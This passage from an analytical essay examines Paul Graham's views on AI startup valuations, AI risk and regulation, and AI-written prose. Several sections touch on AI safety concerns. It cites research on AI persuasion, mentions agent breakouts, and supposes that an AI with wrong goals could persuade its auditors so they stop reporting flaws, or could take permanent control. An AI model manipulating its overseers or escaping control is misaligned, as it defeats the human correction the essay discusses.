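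Some of the growth is certainly real. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reports that a search found no company, in any industry, that had grown as fast at Anthropic's size without relying on acquisitions or government contracts. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion by August, 3.5 times what it was at the start of the year. But these are the two most successful model companies, and the investor Tom Biegala complained in Fortune's *The AI boom is driving valuations sky high almost overnight* (2025) that investors sometimes assume every new one will turn out like them.

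YC's startups are closer to the kind Graham is talking about. According to lobstercap, the winter 2026 batch grew by an average of 14% a week, the fastest in YC's history, and the usual deal valued a company at $40 million, twice as much as three years earlier. Growth of 14% a week would multiply revenue about 900 times in a year, so it can't be expected to last. Growing that fast is also much easier from a tiny base, and 70% of the batch had no revenue when they applied. Only 14 of the companies had reached $1 million in annualised revenue by Demo Day. A company with $1 million in revenue and a $40 million valuation would have a multiple of 40, the same as the faster startup in the example, and most of the batch had less revenue than that. Ashley Smith, an investor quoted in Daily AI News' *It's not your imagination*, said that investors were setting prices "years ahead of traction".

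The revenue figures themselves can overstate what a startup will earn in a year. Startups like to report "annual recurring revenue", which can be a good month's revenue multiplied by twelve. 99d's *But AI companies grow so fast*, an investor's newsletter, points out that the figure often includes customers who are only experimenting or who soon leave.

Revenue growth can't explain the valuation of a company that has nothing to sell. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that by early September 2026 at least nine AI companies founded that year had passed valuations of $1 billion within six months of starting, nearly all of them without a product or revenue. Investors were paying for the founders' records at places like Alibaba and xAI. Huxiu's *23岁，10万用户，估值100亿美元* (2026) describes a personal assistant called Instinct, which had about 100,000 users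 and no published revenue when it entered talks at a valuation of around $10 billion. It had raised money at $2.5 billion less than a month earlier. The new valuation would be about $100,000 per user, and Instinct's founder has said he doesn't want to charge users.

Some headline valuations are also higher than the one at which the main investors put in most of their money. In a two-price round, the lead investor invests mostly at a low valuation and a little at a much higher one, and the company announces only the higher one. In June 2026 Brendan Foody, co-founder of the AI company Mercor, said he had seen the investment firm Sequoia do this six times in six months. Shaun Maguire, a Sequoia partner, admitted that it happened but said it was unfair to single out Sequoia, and Foody agreed that other top firms did it too.

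High prices can also be a tactic. The investor Max Altman told Fortune (*AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months*, 2025) that some startups raise as much as they can from the best funds so that competitors can't. Such prices have little to do with fashion, but they don't reflect growth either. Graham's explanation fits companies like Cursor but fits companies like Instinct badly, and an average over "AI startups" mixes the two kinds.

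### Whether YC companies have grown faster

If AI makes startups grow faster and growth makes them valuable, YC companies since ChatGPT should be worth more than earlier ones were at the same age. Xodarap, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked in 2025 and found no sign of this in *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly than usual (yet)*.

Xodarap had Claude Haiku 3.5, an LLM with web search, look for the valuation of every YC-backed company in each year after it went through YC. Xodarap adjusted the figures for inflation, checked a random sample and verified the fastest growers by hand. Xodarap used companies from 2023 onwards as a proxy for those that use generative AI. These made up 16% of the companies with two years of data, but only one of them, Tennr, was among the twenty that grew most in that time. Their average valuation after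 two years was $13.3 million, compared with $46.1 million for older companies.

The top-twenty result is weaker evidence than it looks. If newer companies were as likely as older ones to make the list, you would expect about three on it, but there would still be roughly a 15% chance of one or none. Half of the twenty also came from batches between 2019 and 2021, and many of those companies reached their second year when low interest rates had pushed startup prices to a peak. The gap in averages is harder to dismiss. Larger recent batches may explain part of it, and Xodarap also suggested that YC's companies might have got worse for other reasons, or that AI might have become good enough only months before.

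Tan had said that the whole winter 2025 batch was growing by 10% a week, which seems to contradict these results. A commenter on the analysis noted that YC has startups report weekly numbers, and that outsiders can't reproduce the figure without seeing them. Both findings could be right, because a startup growing by 10% a week roughly triples in the three months of a batch, and it can do that from a handful of customers and then stall.

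In the later figures, from winter 2026, companies grew faster during the batch and had higher valuations at the end of it, but Xodarap measured neither of these. Higher starting valuations also make a large rise over the next two years harder. Companies with two years of data in 2025 had gone through YC by about mid-2023, before coding agents were much use. The 2024 batches have only now reached the same age, and would be a fairer test of Graham's argument.

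## What Graham has said about AI risk, regulation and everyday harms

In a July 2023 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked Graham why technologists who used to agree on most things had split into those who feared AI would kill everyone and those who thought it would be great. Graham thought they probably differed in what they chose to focus on. He said that people who look for ways AI could be good find plenty of real ones, as do people who look for ways it could be bad. He kept both in mind and expected the results to be "unimaginably good and unimaginably bad".

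This explains how sensible people can disagree, but it doesn't help anyone decide who is right. If AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control (together called existential risk), most of the good outcomes will never happen, so it matters a great deal how likely these catastrophes are. Graham didn't give a probability in the interview or discuss whether AI development should slow down.

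Many AI researchers do give a probability, which they call p(doom). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher's 10% can express enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, though hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Such an estimate may therefore be closer to Graham's unquantified worry than it looks. Others are more definite. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better methods of making AI do what they intend.

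### AI safety as computer security

Graham's most specific worry came from a post by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had written that making safe AI is like writing a secure operating system, because it is hard to do and easy to convince yourself you have done it. Graham called the comparison "absolutely true, and therefore frightening", but for a different reason. He said programmers make an operating system secure by trying, then patching each hole that somebody finds, rather than by working out the principles in the abstract. He said tax codes develop in the same way, as a series of responses to successful tricks.

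Graham left the frightening part unstated, but it is presumably that this method only works if somebody survives each failure. A company can restore its computers after a hack, but it couldn't patch an AI that had already taken permanent control of them. So far, developers have been able to learn from their failures, including the breakouts by AI agents that Aaronson described, because none was catastrophic.

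Graham's comparison mostly holds, though he overstates the case against principles a little. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, did exactly what its specification required. But seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof depended on a precise specification, which nobody has for "safe AI".

He applied the same reasoning to law. He had no idea what AI regulation should look like, but was sure that any rules would be wrong, too strict in some ways and with "huge holes" in others. This prediction isn't an argument against having rules, since tax codes are full of loopholes and still raise money. If anything, his comparison favours laws that governments can revise quickly.

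### Superhuman persuasion

Patching also requires people to notice a problem and agree to fix it, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could interfere with both. In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*.

*AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, an issue of an AI newsletter from the same week, explains why this might happen. The most successful politicians and cult leaders show how persuasive a human mind can be. An AI that only matched them could talk to far more people at once, test different messages and keep the ones that worked. Developers also train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards convincing answers whether or not anyone intended to make the models persuasive. The newsletter dismisses the common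 reply "I wouldn't fall for it" because ordinary human persuasion already works so often.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, described early evidence from a 2025 experiment in which an LLM was more persuasive than people paid to persuade, though its influence weakened as the experiment went on.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI by about 13. The debaters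 had picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI normally sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than they did.

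AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from making more claims. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied.

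In a later experiment with real money, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects are large, but most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also volunteered to spend a quarter of an hour in conversation, which few voters do with a campaign. Altman's prediction has come true for text, since AI persuaded people better than the experts did while people were still better at many other things, but the experiments don't show that its power to persuade is unlimited.

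It may not need to. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a likeable but not necessarily very clever AI that attracts a handful of talented people who become attached to it. They win over a wary politician on its behalf, or discredit people who want to restrict it. The average effect on survey participants is a poor measure of this danger, because the AI would need only a few followers, and they would choose to keep talking to it for months. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that an AI with the wrong goals could persuade its auditors. The auditors would then stop reporting holes, and the patching Graham described would fail.

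### The Pentagon and California's safety bill

On 28 February 2026 Graham advised early-stage startups not to avoid Anthropic for fear of losing sales to the Pentagon. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute at the time, and founders worried that the military wouldn't buy from companies that used Anthropic's models.

This was business advice. A startup with three employees usually has no military customers and may never have any, but a worse model would slow down its work immediately. The trade-off is different for a startup whose main customer is the military. The advice doesn't imply a position on how armed forces should use AI, since someone could strongly support or oppose autonomous weapons and still agree with it. It also didn't obviously favour YC's financial interests, because YC owns a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

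YC itself did take a position on an AI bill, SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers if their failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

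In June of that year YC organised a letter from startup founders opposing the bill. They objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and feared that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open models, which many startups use. Wiener replied that the bill didn't apply to startups, whose models cost far less than the threshold, and that critics had invented some of the penalties they complained about. He was right about the threshold, but that didn't fully answer the founders, who also worried about losing access to models that large companies gave away.

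The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom argued that it would regulate expensive models even in harmless uses and ignore cheaper ones in dangerous uses. His argument closely resembles Graham's prediction about overregulation and holes, but the resemblance doesn't show that Graham opposed the bill. YC's letter set out the institution's view, and Graham could expect every AI law to have flaws and still want one.

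### Emails that feel like lies

Graham has been much more definite about AI-written prose. On 25 May 2026 he complained that many founders' emails were now written in a "hard-hitting journalistic style" that no founder had used before. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that he had never knowingly finished reading an email signed by a person but written by an AI, because "it feels like being lied to". He also thought less of the sender, who either couldn't write well without help or believed they couldn't. According to the news site The Decoder, he wasn't against people using AI, provided they used it in the right way.

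His reaction may not be typical. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. An email under a false name is different, though, because the reader learns about the AI only by discovering the deception.

Graham had given a broader reason for concern in his October 2024 essay *Writes and Write-Nots*, which Mind Matters quotes. He argued that writing well is hard because it requires clear thinking, which is itself hard. Until recently, people whose jobs required writing had to learn it unless they could pay someone or plagiarise, but AI has removed that pressure. He therefore expected that some people would write well and others wouldn't be able to write at all, with no one in between. He thought this dangerous because people who don't write lose a way of thinking. He compared writing to physical strength, which most people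 once got from their work and now have to get from exercise.

The comparison with exercise is good, but it also weakens the gloomier reading, since plenty of people do exercise. Writing and thinking are also less closely linked than Graham suggests. An engineer can think through a problem in a diagram, and someone who argues with an AI over five drafts may think harder than someone who quickly writes one alone. His argument fits best when a person has to form an opinion from scratch and accepts the first one an AI produces.

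This is also in some tension with his enthusiasm for AI-written code. Programming requires clear thinking too, yet he reports with approval that AI writes most of the code at YC's startups. The two views may be compatible because customers want software that works, whoever wrote it, while an investor reading a founder's email mainly wants to learn how the founder thinks. An AI-written email is a poor guide to that, even when every sentence is true.

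### Whether the wording gives AI away

All of this assumes that Graham can recognize AI-written emails, which is why his word "knowingly" matters. If one fooled him, he would have read it to the end and counted it as human, so he can't tell from his inbox how many he misses.

In April 2024 Graham posted that he had received an email proposing a new project, then noticed that it used the word "delve". He apparently suspected that AI had written it. That month Willison noted that articles on the medical research site PubMed were using the word between 10 and 100 times as often as a few years earlier. But many Nigerians objected to Graham's post, because "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian formal English. AI companies often hire people in countries such as Nigeria to compare an LLM's answers and vote for the better one, and the journalist Alex Hern suggested that training on those votes could have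 taught the models these workers' vocabulary. If so, readers who treat "delve" as a sign of AI would wrongly suspect some of the people whose English the models had picked up. Willison found this theory "pretty solid", but its plausibility doesn't prove it.

The arithmetic of Graham's old spam filter shows the problem. If, to use invented numbers, AI writes 10% of the emails he gets from strangers, and "delve" is 20 times as common in those as in human ones, an email containing the word has about a 69% chance of being from an AI. For a group of writers who use "delve" five times as often as other people do, the word is only four times as common in AI emails as in theirs, and the chance falls to 31%. His filter avoided this by weighing many words at once, which a person who looks only for "delve" doesn't do.

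In July 2026 Graham posted about a grammar mistake that he found reassuring, presumably because it suggested that a person had written the text. Mistakes are a useful sign of human writing only while few people fake them. Anyone can ask an LLM to leave in an error or two, and founders who read Graham's posts now have a reason to. Looking for mistakes also fails to identify honest writers who check their grammar carefully.

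Software doesn't necessarily do better. In an informal test, Ninjas and Robots' *Paul Graham Flagged For AI Use* ran a fake article, a blog post and one of Graham's own essays from 2013 through several measures. Apple's on-device model gave the essay the highest AI score of the three, 90 out of 100. The essay also had the lowest perplexity, a supposed sign of AI writing, which means that GPT-2, an older LLM, could predict its next words most easily. A purpose-built detector from the early ChatGPT period gave all three texts 0%. Three texts are far too few to rank detectors, and GPT-2 may have predicted Graham's essay more easily because it was in the training data. But ChatGPT didn't exist in 2013, so the first two measures were plainly picking up something other than AI authorship.

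In September 2026 Graham counted 59 replies, 34 of them (58%) hidden. That is a lot of unwanted text, but it doesn't measure how much AI wrote. People on X can hide replies for any reason, the site also hides suspected spam, and well-known accounts attract more spam than most.

### Writing that AI can't find

In October 2026 Graham posted about the opposite problem, which is that AI can't find writing behind a paywall. Goedecke makes a similar point, and thinks writers should keep their work free to read so that AI helps spread their ideas. He advises them against changing their style to suit AI, because nobody knows which style would suit it.

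Some paywalls block people more effectively than they block AI. Digital Scholarship's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) quotes a report on Atlas and Comet, web browsers with built-in AI agents. Both could read a subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review* because the site sent the whole text and then covered it with a pop-up. The site also couldn't distinguish Atlas's agent from a person using Chrome. But an agent can't get around a paywall if the site sends the text only to subscribers. And if a publisher blocks the crawlers that AI companies use to collect pages, an LLM may never identify an article as worth opening, even if it could read the text.

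Whether writers should care that AI passes on their ideas depends on how they make a living. Graham's essays are free and he doesn't need income from them, so he loses nothing. Businesses that sell advertising lose the visit, so staying open to AI may mean giving away what they sell. ykevinzhang (2026), in *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*, reports that Reddit's shares fell 29% in a day that autumn because Google's AI answers were sending it fewer readers, even though its quarterly revenue had grown by 53%. Reddit has since moved to limit its posts to people who log in.
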